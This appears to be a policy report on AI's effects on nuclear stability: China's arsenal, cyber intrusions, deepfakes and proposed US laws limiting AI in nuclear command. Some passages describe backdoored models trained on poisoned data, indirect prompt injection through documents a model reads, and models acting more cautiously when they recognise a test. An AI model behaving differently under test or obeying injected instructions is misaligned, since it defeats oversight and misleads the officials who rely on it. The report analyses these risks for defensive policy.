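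The last response is to use nuclear weapons early. A weaker state could not disarm the United States by firing first, but it might launch a limited strike before it lost the rest of its weapons, hoping to frighten its enemy into stopping a conventional war. Such a war could threaten nuclear forces even if nobody planned a disarming strike. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an attack aimed at conventional missiles could destroy nuclear ones. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan, and warns that similar attacks planned by AI could provoke nuclear retaliation.

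### Is China's build-up an example?

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that the main cause of this growth is fear for the survival of China's forces. China designed its earlier arsenal to retaliate against Soviet cities. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary and worried that US missile defences and counterforce weapons could leave China unable to retaliate reliably.

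Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16, before the recent advances in AI, so AI-aided tracking is unlikely to have started the build-up. If Zhang is right, the case still shows that a government can more than double its arsenal because it doubts its second-strike capability.

Other specialists give more weight to politics. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) reviews explanations for the build-up that include US missile defence, a possible war over Taiwan, Xi's ambitions and China's wish for great-power status, but not AI. According to Semafor, Tong Zhao thinks the build-up came largely from a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was encouraging the United States to be assertive.

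These explanations lead to different forecasts. If China mainly wants its forces to survive, the growth of its arsenal should depend on what the United States builds, as Zhang expects. If it mainly wants status or influence, the growth could continue even after its forces were secure. Cheng thinks China probably does not seek to match the US arsenal, which fits the first explanation better but does not rule out the second.

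China's nuclear expansion offers another clue. Since 2020 it has built about 320 silos, which are easy to find. An attacker using two warheads per silo would need about 640 to destroy them all, nearly two-thirds of the number on deployed US submarines. China is also probably moving towards "early warning counterstrike", its version of launch on warning, which suits silos. The newer DF-31B missile seems to have mobile and silo versions, according to Kristensen and colleagues, so China is not relying on hiding alone.

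China has been slower to loosen control. Its top civilian leaders have kept a tight hold on nuclear operations even where this made the weapons easier to destroy, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*. That may be changing at sea. US officials suggest privately that Chinese submarines might be carrying nuclear-armed missiles on patrol.

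### Left of launch

The US military uses the phrase "left of launch", meaning earlier than launch on a timeline, for cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers that stop missiles before they leave the ground. The heads of the Army and Navy used it in a 2014 memo that called for cheaper ways to supplement missile defence. The New Republic reports that such methods helped to spoil North Korean missile tests during the Obama administration.

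Disabling a missile on the ground avoids the problem of finding it among decoys in space, and a few successes could matter a great deal against a small arsenal. But the attacker has to act before it knows that a launch is coming. In 2019 a Pentagon review made attacks on enemy missiles before launch part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and measures to protect targets. Laura Grego, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that this amounted to a first-strike capability. Gen. Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome missile-defence programme, has said that such attacks will be a core part of it. Russia and China have jointly objected that the programme encourages weapons for destroying missiles before launch.

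AI affects these operations through the intelligence they depend on. Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract, sells software that forecasts what adversaries will do. In 2023 it made about 32,000 predictions, of which 78% were correct. The company says it also helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others might have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

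As with missile warning, an overall success rate is a poor guide to accuracy on rare events. Suppose an enemy is preparing a nuclear launch on one crisis day in 1,000, and software is right on 78% of the days with preparations and 78% of the days without. Only about one in 280 of its warnings would be correct. Rhombus's predictions covered many subjects, so its accuracy on launches could be better or worse. A false warning could lead the United States to attack a nuclear power that had no plan to fire.

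Preparing to disable an enemy's missiles by cyberattack in a crisis is also dangerous, because the attacker would probably need access to the enemy's networks beforehand. If the enemy discovered the intrusion, it could not reliably tell whether the attacker meant to stop a launch or to prepare a disarming strike.

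## Could AI-aided hacking or fake media start a nuclear crisis?

A hacker or forger probably could not launch a US nuclear weapon, because crews fire only on an order with valid codes. But either could mislead the people who decide whether to launch. An intruder might make warning screens go blank, and a forged video might show a rival's leader announcing an attack. Such deception would be most dangerous when a conventional war had already made a nuclear attack seem possible.

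### What an intruder could do

Disabling an enemy's warning systems or cutting its communications with its forces would help a first strike, so a government that loses either in a crisis will suspect that a strike is coming.

| The intruder's action | What officials would notice | Why it could raise the risk | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinds warning systems | Missing data from some sensors | The loss looks like the start of an attack | Several sensors of different kinds |
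| Corrupts data | Readings that seem normal but are false | Officers might see a false attack or miss a real one | Direct sensor feeds to compare with the combined picture |
| Cuts communications | Silence from some forces | Leaders may fire early for fear of losing the means to give orders | Backup radio links and command aircraft |
| Only spies | Traces of an intruder, but no damage | The access could serve a later strike | Experience of routine spying, and direct contact with the other side |

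In October 2010 a launch centre in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for about 45 minutes. The Air Force blamed a hardware fault and said it could still have launched the missiles by other means. During a war, officers would have had to rule out sabotage before treating the loss of contact as a malfunction.

Conventional fighting could cause the same suspicion by accident, because most US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems also serve conventional forces. For example, the infrared satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also track shorter-range missiles in regional wars. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued that an enemy might attack such systems only to win a conventional war, but Washington might mistake the attack for the first move in a nuclear one. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on US command and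 warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider nuclear use. An intruder could also reach a nuclear system unintentionally, because a cyber failure can spread quickly between networked systems, as Chaudhry and Klein point out.

Spying is the most common reason to break into a military network, so how alarming an intrusion looks depends on how likely officials already think an attack is. Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its rival is preparing a nuclear strike. Suppose it also expects to find an intruder in its warning network half the time if the rival is preparing a strike, and 5% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, finding an intruder should raise its estimate to only about 1%. If a war has already raised the estimate to 10%, the same discovery should raise it to about 53%.

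More AI-aided hacking could make each discovered intrusion less alarming. If ordinary intruders turned up 25% of the time instead of 5%, finding one in wartime would justify raising the estimated chance of a strike from 10% to only 18%. But officials would have to know that ordinary intrusions had become more common, and remember it under pressure.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open AI models with software that defenders had designed to test their own networks (*Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, Folha de Pernambuco). The NCSC found them exploiting old weaknesses, such as guessable passwords, and no new flaws. But the attacks were faster, because AI tools could find in minutes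 a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years (*UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, UA.News).

The FBI also warned that hackers were using AI for several stages of an intrusion with little human involvement. Their targets since at least October had included critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, US officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China of using an AI tool to breach several federal systems, including an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information and an FBI database of warrants. US agencies have not publicly confirmed the suspicion, and China denies it.

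These attacks are weak evidence about nuclear systems, because the tools mainly look for badly protected services that anyone can reach over the internet. The forecasts matter more. In its annual review, the NCSC forecasts that AI-powered malware will hit British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The NCSC also thinks attackers are more likely to use AI to expand existing methods than to find new flaws. But in the week before the review, AI helped uncover two new critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites.

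A breach closer to the nuclear mission came to light in November. Hackers had entered Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, according to Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force's flagship Cloud One platform*. Cloud One runs software that combines air-defence radar data from across North America, and another program that tracks munitions at more than 200 sites. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far the intrusion went or whether they took anything. The Air Force would neither confirm nor deny the breach. Air-defence radars detect aircraft and cruise missiles, and a separate network warns of ballistic missiles. Still, an enemy able to alter the combined radar data could show bombers that don't exist or hide real ones.

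In 2025 intruders also entered the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software. The same campaign hit more than 400 organisations, and investigators attributed it to Chinese groups, according to SC Media's *US intelligence site breached*. A campaign this broad looks more like opportunism than a plan to target nuclear weapons. In the same period the agency that runs US spy satellites disclosed a breach of an unclassified contracting website, which may have exposed information on the Golden Dome missile-defence programme. Such information could help an intruder plan a later attack on a system not connected to the internet.

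### How well protected are the weapons?

The fullest public audit, the GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), covers weapons in general. It reported that Pentagon testers routinely found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. Two testers got into one system in an hour and took control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Officials in charge of the weapons often thought their systems were secure and dismissed some results as unrealistic. For security reasons, the GAO did not name the weapons, so the report does not establish how exposed the nuclear ones were.

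Less is public about NC3 itself. A law passed in 2017 requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess every year whether it could withstand a cyberattack, but the results are classified.

Age and isolation have protected the US nuclear command system from hacking. The GAO found in 2016 that a system for sending messages to nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s IBM computer with eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019, but the officer in charge told the trade publication C4ISRNET, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." Hackers and AI models also have much less experience with such machines than with ordinary office software.

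Isolating a network from the internet makes an intrusion harder but does not rule it out. In 2008 malicious software spread through classified US military networks after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop in the Middle East. An attacker using this method still needs a person to carry the drive into a secure site, but AI can help deceive that person.

Modernisation will remove some of the protection that NC3 gained from old equipment that was separate from other systems. Hays notes that moving from analogue to digital equipment makes NC3 faster and more resilient but opens it to cyberattack and electronic interference, and that the military must now secure its suppliers as well. The old equipment cannot be kept indefinitely, because spare parts and people who understand it become scarce. The designers of the new network will have to build in the separation that the old equipment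 had by default.

### Finding flaws first

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws before an enemy does. In its trial, a British government project called DROMOS used leading AI models to search official software and found hundreds of possible weaknesses, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Defenders have an advantage because they hold the full source code and can search it for as long as they like, while attackers usually have to work from outside.

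But the defender has to find nearly every flaw. If a program has 50 serious flaws and the AI has an independent 95% chance of finding each, it will find them all only 8% of the time. The program still needs to be isolated, so that attackers can't reach it and use the flaws that remain.

Repairs carry risks too. In November the National Security Agency's internal network, which holds classified information, went offline. Sources linked the outage to urgent repairs for the PHP flaws, according to CBS News' *U.S. Air Force cloud platform breached by hackers, report says*. A similar outage in a warning system would leave officers unsure whether their own technicians or an enemy had caused it. Operators of nuclear systems therefore need to test repairs on a copy first. This takes time, and AI is shortening the time attackers need. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC expected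 attacks on systems without the latest repairs to increase.

### Data poisoning and deceived sensors

AI also adds weaknesses to the system that uses it. An attacker has to break into a computer to change a rule that engineers have written, but can change a model's behaviour from outside through data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in its training data.

Crude poisoning makes a model less accurate overall, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model behaves normally until a particular feature appears in its input, and testers who do not know the feature are unlikely to include it. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to give a language model a backdoor. The number was the same for a small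 model and for one trained on more than 20 times as much text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and sabotage more useful to an attacker may be harder to plant.

Missile-warning software would learn mostly from the military's own recordings, which outsiders cannot easily edit. But some of those recordings show other countries' test launches, so a rival controls part of the training data. Because the examples are scarce, each one has more influence on the software. Intelligence analysts' tools are easier to tamper with, since commercial language models learn from text that anyone can publish.

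An attacker can also mislead a model after training. The NCSC warned in 2025 that hostile groups would "almost certainly" exploit AI tools connected to an organisation's data, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. One method it named, indirect prompt injection, hides instructions in material that a language model will read. Intelligence services are unusually exposed to this because their work includes reading documents written by adversaries.

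Deceiving sensors is an older tactic that can fool people as well as software, and it is normally used to hide something. Few states would want to make it look as if they were attacking, because that would invite retaliation. A false warning of an attack would therefore mainly serve someone who wanted two other countries to fight.

### How a fake could reach a leader

Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, observe that nearly any party to a conflict can now forge realistic audio, video and text from the other side's officials. A forgery might spread on social media until journalists and then ministers saw it. It might also arrive as a phone call in a familiar voice, or an analyst might unknowingly include it in a report.

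In the Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations describes how publicly available media could enter the warning process. Officials who see signs of an attack would look for confirmation in classified and unclassified sources, which might include satellite data, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news, and then decide what to report to their superiors. A fake video might lead a US leader to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on an ally. Dumbacher also notes that President Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes.

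A forged launch order would be much harder to use because it would lack valid codes, but orders to conventional units and conversations between officials often have weaker protection. In December 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials, with activity going back to 2023, according to National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). Some impostors asked for a code that would sync their device with the victim's contact list, which could supply further targets.

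Earlier that year someone used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* cites voice cloning of senior officials as a reason for urgent international cooperation on AI.

### Have fakes changed any decisions?

The best-known wartime deepfakes seem to have had very little effect. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's invasion, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The government had warned the public to expect one, Zelensky quickly denied it, and Ukrainian forces fought on. In June 2023 hackers used stations near the Ukrainian border to broadcast a fake speech in which President Putin announced a general mobilisation, and the Kremlin disowned it the same day.

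During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting that Pakistan had lost two fighter aircraft. The investigative group Bellingcat traced the footage to a 2024 press conference. The video had about 700,000 views before users of X attached a correction, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim. There is no public sign that the video affected either government's military decisions, though it may have made Indians more confident that the war was going well.

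All three forgeries appeared in public, where the person they imitated could answer. A false claim inside official channels can travel further because fewer people see it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed such a case, although it was an error and not a forgery. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

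Armed US personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air before officials checked the report more closely, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. One source said the incident "almost started a war". Many decisions lie between boarding a cargo ship and using nuclear weapons, so *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) overstates the danger when it treats the incident as a possible route to human extinction. The case does show that a false claim in official formatting can nearly lead to military action. A forger who got one false document into the analyst's sources might have achieved the same result.

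In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) argues for better institutional safeguards rather than better digital tools for spotting fakes. The ship incident supports this, because someone stopped the operation by asking where the report came from. Dumbacher wants intelligence agencies to record the origin of AI-derived material and tell policymakers when it is synthetic, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already does for machine-generated content.

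### Provocation by a third party

The closest precedent for an outsider provoking a nuclear-armed state is a hoax phone call made without AI. In November 2008, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened President Asif Ali Zardari of Pakistan with war. An Indian attack was plausible at the time, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert until diplomats established that the minister had made no such call. The newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was a militant in a Pakistani prison. Voice cloning would make the same deception easier today.

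Hackers can also shift blame. Russian military hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues that pointed to North Korea. Investigators discovered the deception, but only after more analysis than a president would have time for during a missile attack.

A provocateur's fake can start a nuclear crisis only if it arrives when both governments already expect the worst, survives a direct call between them, and leads the target to act before anyone checks it. Most forgeries will fail one of these tests, but cheap AI tools let a group make many attempts, of which only one needs to succeed.

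### Do leaders' beliefs matter if launch procedures are sound?

A deepfake is unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself, because the United States relies on satellites and radars to warn of an attack, and a launch requires coded orders. A fake could be more dangerous if it coincided with another warning, because sensors can detect missiles but officials must judge what the other side intends.

That judgement can matter a great deal. In the earlier false-alarm example, the same alarm was 9% likely to be real in peacetime and 91% likely in a crisis. If a forgery convinces a leader in peacetime that such a crisis is under way, the leader will treat a false alarm as very probably genuine. The forger does not have to hack the warning system, but one who could would be able to cause a false alarm instead of waiting for one.

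Leaders sometimes form beliefs about nuclear intentions from public sources. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a fake news story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Asif replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The exchange did not escalate, but it was public and the two countries were not in a crisis.

Governments can also deliberately spread false claims about intentions. In October 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The United States, Britain and France rejected the claim, and international inspectors found no evidence for it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) introduced an article by Polina Sinovets arguing that this campaign, which included deepfakes, risked a war between NATO and Russia. The article ran alongside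 an essay by Herbert Lin with three imagined scenarios in which AI shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and confuses the signals that nuclear powers send each other.

Fakes can also make genuine messages harder to believe. A leader trying to end a crisis may record a real statement of restraint, and the other side may dismiss it as fake. Direct lines between governments help, provided each side can be sure who is speaking.

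Having time to check is the best protection against most of these deceptions. Officials exposed the 2008 call, the dirty-bomb claim and the false ship report by checking them, which they could do because no missiles were in flight. Dumbacher argues that the United States can put accuracy before speed because its forces could retaliate after an attack. A state that doubts its second-strike capability has less time to check, so a forgery aimed at it would be more dangerous.

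## What limits could the United States put on AI in its own nuclear operations?

Current US policy keeps AI out of the launch decision but allows it in most of the work leading up to it, and a president can rescind nearly all of the rules. Several senators proposed stronger limits in 2026, mostly in the draft National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027 or in bills meant to influence it. None had become law by the start of December. The simplest proposal, a ban on AI launch decisions, would have almost no downside. Limits on AI in warning and advice would address accidents that are more likely to happen, but they are much harder to write and enforce.

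### A ban on AI launch decisions

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three House members, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons. According to Executive Gov, it would have barred federal spending on a launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control". It did not pass, but senators proposed several similar bans in 2026. What each ban would cover depends on its wording. The last two columns of the table below are interpretations, since no court or agency has applied any of these texts.

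| Proposal | What AI could not do | Automatic retaliation chosen by a president in advance | AI that relays an order the president has just given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey and colleagues, 2023 | Launch without "meaningful human control" | Banned, if control must apply to the particular attack | Allowed |
| Slotkin, March 2026 | Carry out "launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" | Banned | Possibly banned |
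| Gillibrand, June 2026 | The same, and select nuclear targets | Banned | Possibly banned |
| Coons and Reed, and the Senate committee, June 2026 | Make the "decision to initiate the launch" | Arguable | Allowed |

Under the Senate committee's wording, a supporter of Lowther and McGiffin's "dead hand" could argue that the president had already made the decision by choosing a response in peacetime. The ban might therefore allow the most dangerous system it is meant to prevent. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* avoids this problem by covering the "execution" of a launch, but that word might also rule out software that reroutes a valid order when a link fails. Congress could solve both problems by requiring a person to give the order for each launch after the attack has begun.

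The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June, has one advantage over the others because it prohibits "autonomy" as well as AI and defines autonomy to include anything that makes an action automatic. It would therefore cover a system that followed fixed rules, as the Soviet Perimeter did, even if lawyers argued that such a system was not AI.

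A launch ban would change little for the military, because Strategic Command already prohibits AI from authorising nuclear operations. Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) presents the ban as a way to protect presidential power by keeping the launch decision "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". This framing may help explain why the ban has support in both parties. Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted a ban in the main text of the NDAA. Slotkin took its inclusion as a sign of bipartisan agreement, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

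The benefit is also small in the short term, since no US official has publicly proposed letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The ban's main advantage is that a president could not rescind it, whereas President Trump rescinded the executive branch's clearest prohibition in June.

### The fiscal 2027 NDAA in December 2026

The Senate committee finished its draft, its first attempt to regulate military AI, on 10 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

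The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) lists Slotkin, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly among those who voted against it, although all three had written AI limits of their own. Their votes are weak evidence of their views on AI, because the bill also authorises more than $1.1 trillion in defence spending. On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 eight days later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

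The House approached AI differently. In May, a subcommittee published its part of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which would make the Pentagon update its policies on AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The summary lists no ban on AI launch decisions, but the full House bill could still include one, because another subcommittee handles nuclear forces. A final law that combined the two approaches would ban AI launch decisions and require rules for the software that advises the people who make them.

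According to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026), negotiators were still working on a compromise on 28 November. Greenberg Traurig's examples of unresolved differences include a proposed command for robotic systems and limits on contractors' share buybacks, but not the nuclear ban. If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire.

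The ban could survive that outcome. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee that would write the next bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming Democratic chairs have promised more oversight of AI companies.

### A ban on AI in nuclear targeting

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would also forbid the Pentagon to use AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". This ban addresses the danger that software could put a wrong entry on a target list and nobody would notice for years.

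It is hard to say at what point software begins to select targets. Machine learning already sorts the satellite images that much US nuclear targeting relies on. Elsewhere, the bill defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. It lets such a weapon identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank the ones the operator has chosen. If officials read the nuclear ban in the same way, software could not write a target list, but it could still determine which sites the people writing the list see.

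The bill also has overlapping rules on nuclear target selection. It bans AI for that purpose, but lists the same use among those that need written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The approval requirement may be a fallback in case Congress weakens the ban, but officials or their lawyers could cite it as evidence that an approved system is legal.

A strict ban would also give up some safety, since machine learning might prevent mistakes like the Belgrade embassy bombing. Congress could keep that benefit by letting AI flag entries on a target list but not add any. If software flagged a listed building as a possible embassy, the only effect would be that people checked it again.

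Gillibrand's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which left the targeting ban out of the NDAA.

### Human control at every step

The Biden administration's 2022 promise covered actions "informing" the president's decision as well as those carrying it out. To make that promise law, Congress would have to require a responsible person with real control at each important step, including the warning assessment, the threat briefing, the choice of options and the order itself. This would address automation bias, misleading summaries and missing dissents, which a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would not.

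Congress would have to name the steps that require human approval, because people cannot approve every automated action. Warning sensors, for example, already process their data and raise alerts by themselves.

Gillibrand's bill comes closest to describing what real control takes. For each high-risk use of AI, it requires an accountable decision-maker, or chain of them, who has:

- the commander's intent in writing;
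- training in how the system fails;
- information that explains the basis for its important outputs;
- the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override it;
- a procedure for passing doubts upward.

The requirement to explain outputs is seriously weakened because it applies only "to the extent technically feasible", so it would be loosest for the models that are hardest to explain. Congress could reverse the incentive this creates to use such models by barring models that nobody can explain from the most sensitive steps.

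If four extra checks each took 30 seconds, they would use up two of the roughly seven minutes the president has in a missile attack under Blair's timetable. In a crisis that lasts for days, a two-minute delay would hardly matter. A sensible law might therefore require full checks in slower crises and, for missile warning, require only that officers see the satellite and radar results separately.

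Chaudhry and Klein support such limits, while Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy works against them. The House subcommittee's draft would require rules for human involvement in AI that advises on the use of force, but it would let the Pentagon write them.

### Limits by function

The Federation of American Scientists suggests basing the limits on the AI's job. AI would have no launch authority, and decision-support tools would have narrow, defined roles. The government would focus early experiments on maintenance, logistics, finding software flaws, sorting images and helping to verify agreements, where failures are easier to manage. Participants in the February meeting did not individually endorse these options.

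The proposal also includes "firebreaks", which are barriers that stop a support tool from gradually being used to make decisions. The military would need a new review, new tests and new authorisation before using a tool for something more sensitive. Suppose a base uses a language model to summarise repair reports, and an officer starts pasting in intelligence reports because it works well. The base is now using AI for threat assessment, though nobody decided that it should. A firebreak could be a written rule or a physical barrier, such as running the model on a network that intelligence reports never reach.

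Long's example of the president's book of strike plans shows the same drift at the highest level. Each change, from putting the book on a tablet to having AI recommend a plan, looks small compared with the one before it. A firebreak would force officials to judge the recommendation as a new use of AI.

Classifying AI tools by function works only if officials trace each tool's output to its final use. The federation lists image sorting among the lower-risk applications, but the sorted images feed into nuclear target lists. Officials would also have to record each tool's users, data and outputs, which would be a large task across the many systems involved in command and control.

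No bill adopts this scheme in full. The Coons-Reed bill sorts AI into two levels by how much harm a failure would do, while Gillibrand's definition of high-risk AI treats nuclear command and control as a single category.

### How four limits would treat one tool

Strategic Command could build software that ranks the president's prepared strike options from best to worst. During a crisis, the president might see a strike on enemy silos at the top and choose it within two minutes.

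| Limit | Could the president use the tool this way? | What the limit would change |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI launch decisions | Yes | Nothing, because the president makes the decision |
| Ban on AI in nuclear targeting | Probably | The tool could rank plans that people wrote but could not choose targets for a new one |
| Human control at every step | Not in this form | The president would need to see the evidence and how the ranking depends on its weights, and have waiting as an option |
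| Limits by function | Not without a new authorisation | Staff might use the tool to compare plans in peacetime, but a firebreak would keep it out of an emergency conference |

The limit closest to becoming law would therefore not affect this tool. The tool might even escape review under the Coons-Reed bill, which requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons and other AI capabilities but exempts "systems that are not weapon systems". Lawyers could argue either way about whether a program that ranks nuclear strikes but fires nothing is a weapon system.

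### Testing people and software together

Testing software alone can miss how it affects the people using it. Suppose existing software is wrong in 5% of cases and officers catch 90% of its errors, so errors get through in 0.5% of cases. If new software is wrong in only 1% of cases, but officers trust it more and catch only half of its errors, errors still get through in 0.5% of cases. A test of the software alone would show a fivefold improvement, even though the officers and software together are no more accurate than before.

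The federation therefore wants tests designed for each nuclear use, with real operators, false alarms, deliberate attacks and checks for declining accuracy over time. In an essay for the February meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment also proposes extending the programme that screens people who work with nuclear weapons, citing reported cases in which using AI changed people's behaviour.

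Language models pose a testing problem that older software does not. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that some of their models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. If a model behaves more cautiously during a test than in use, it will look safer than it is.

Nuclear crews spend almost all their time on routine work and exercises. Testers can easily make a test resemble an exercise, but a model might also mistake a real crisis for an exercise and recommend the bolder moves that players make in war games. Testers could run the same crisis twice, once with signs that it is an exercise and once without, and compare the advice. A difference would be a reason to reject the model. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence in the model's favour, because it might have recognised both as tests.

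Suppliers also replace their models often. If a full test takes six months and a new model arrives every three months, each model will be out of date by the time testers approve it. The military could keep a tested version for years, as it does with other nuclear equipment, but it would give up improvements and have to fix old flaws itself.

Under the Coons-Reed bill, each verification would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". Covering variants is risky for language models because closely related models can give different advice. In Touchent's nuclear game, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the same company released under the same version number, usually gave opposite advice when neither side was ahead.

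The Senate committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office do the testing. The administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. A strong testing law would achieve little without the staff to carry it out.

### Fail-safe reviews that cover AI

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive internal examination of how nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered one in 1990, and a committee under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick recommended changes to nuclear safeguards. Congress required a new independent review in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2022, partly because cyber threats had emerged since the earlier one.

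The Pentagon does not appear to have published the findings of that review, so outsiders cannot tell whether it examined AI. Even if it did, Hegseth's order that officials make new commercial models available within 30 days of release came about four years after Congress asked for the review.

A new review could look for the hidden influence that worries Shanahan. Reviewers could trace a sample of sentences from past threat briefings back to their sources, note every point at which software had sorted, summarised or translated something, and ask what the briefing would have contained if that software had been wrong. This would reveal AI that entered nuclear work through an ordinary intelligence office and so would not appear on a list of approved nuclear tools.

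A fail-safe review needs no new restriction on the military, and the Pentagon could order one without Congress. It would take up the time of experts with high security clearances, and it would go out of date as offices adopted new tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has campaigned for such reviews for years. None of the main AI bills of 2026 centres on one.

### Procurement, audits and incident reports

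The procurement standards that Chaudhry and Klein proposed could catch faults such as poisoned training data before a tool reached a crew. But Hegseth's 30-day target leaves little time for such testing. The House subcommittee's draft contains both a reporting programme for AI failures and a framework for deploying new models faster, and the two could conflict.

Audits are most useful when the auditor has no stake in the result. The Coons-Reed bill would give the main reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and has reasons to want new technology adopted. The operational test office and the GAO are more independent, and the GAO's October survey of Pentagon AI projects is an example of what an outside auditor can find.

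Incident reporting has support in both chambers. The House draft would create a programme to track and fix AI failures, and the Senate committee's text would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Gillibrand's bill would also require companies that supply the most capable models to report theft or tampering within 72 hours, and serious flaws or undisclosed behaviour such as deception within seven days. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress.

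Such a record should include near misses like the false report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. The public learned of that incident from journalists. Staff may hide mistakes if reporting them harms their careers. To address this, civil aviation lets pilots report errors confidentially and with some protection from punishment, and the Pentagon could do the same.

### Human control over all lethal force

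A conventional weapon could start a nuclear crisis, for example if a drone sent to destroy China's conventional missiles hit a DF-26 carrying a nuclear warhead. That danger supports Chaudhry and Klein's proposal for a law requiring meaningful human control over any potentially lethal use of conventional weapons.

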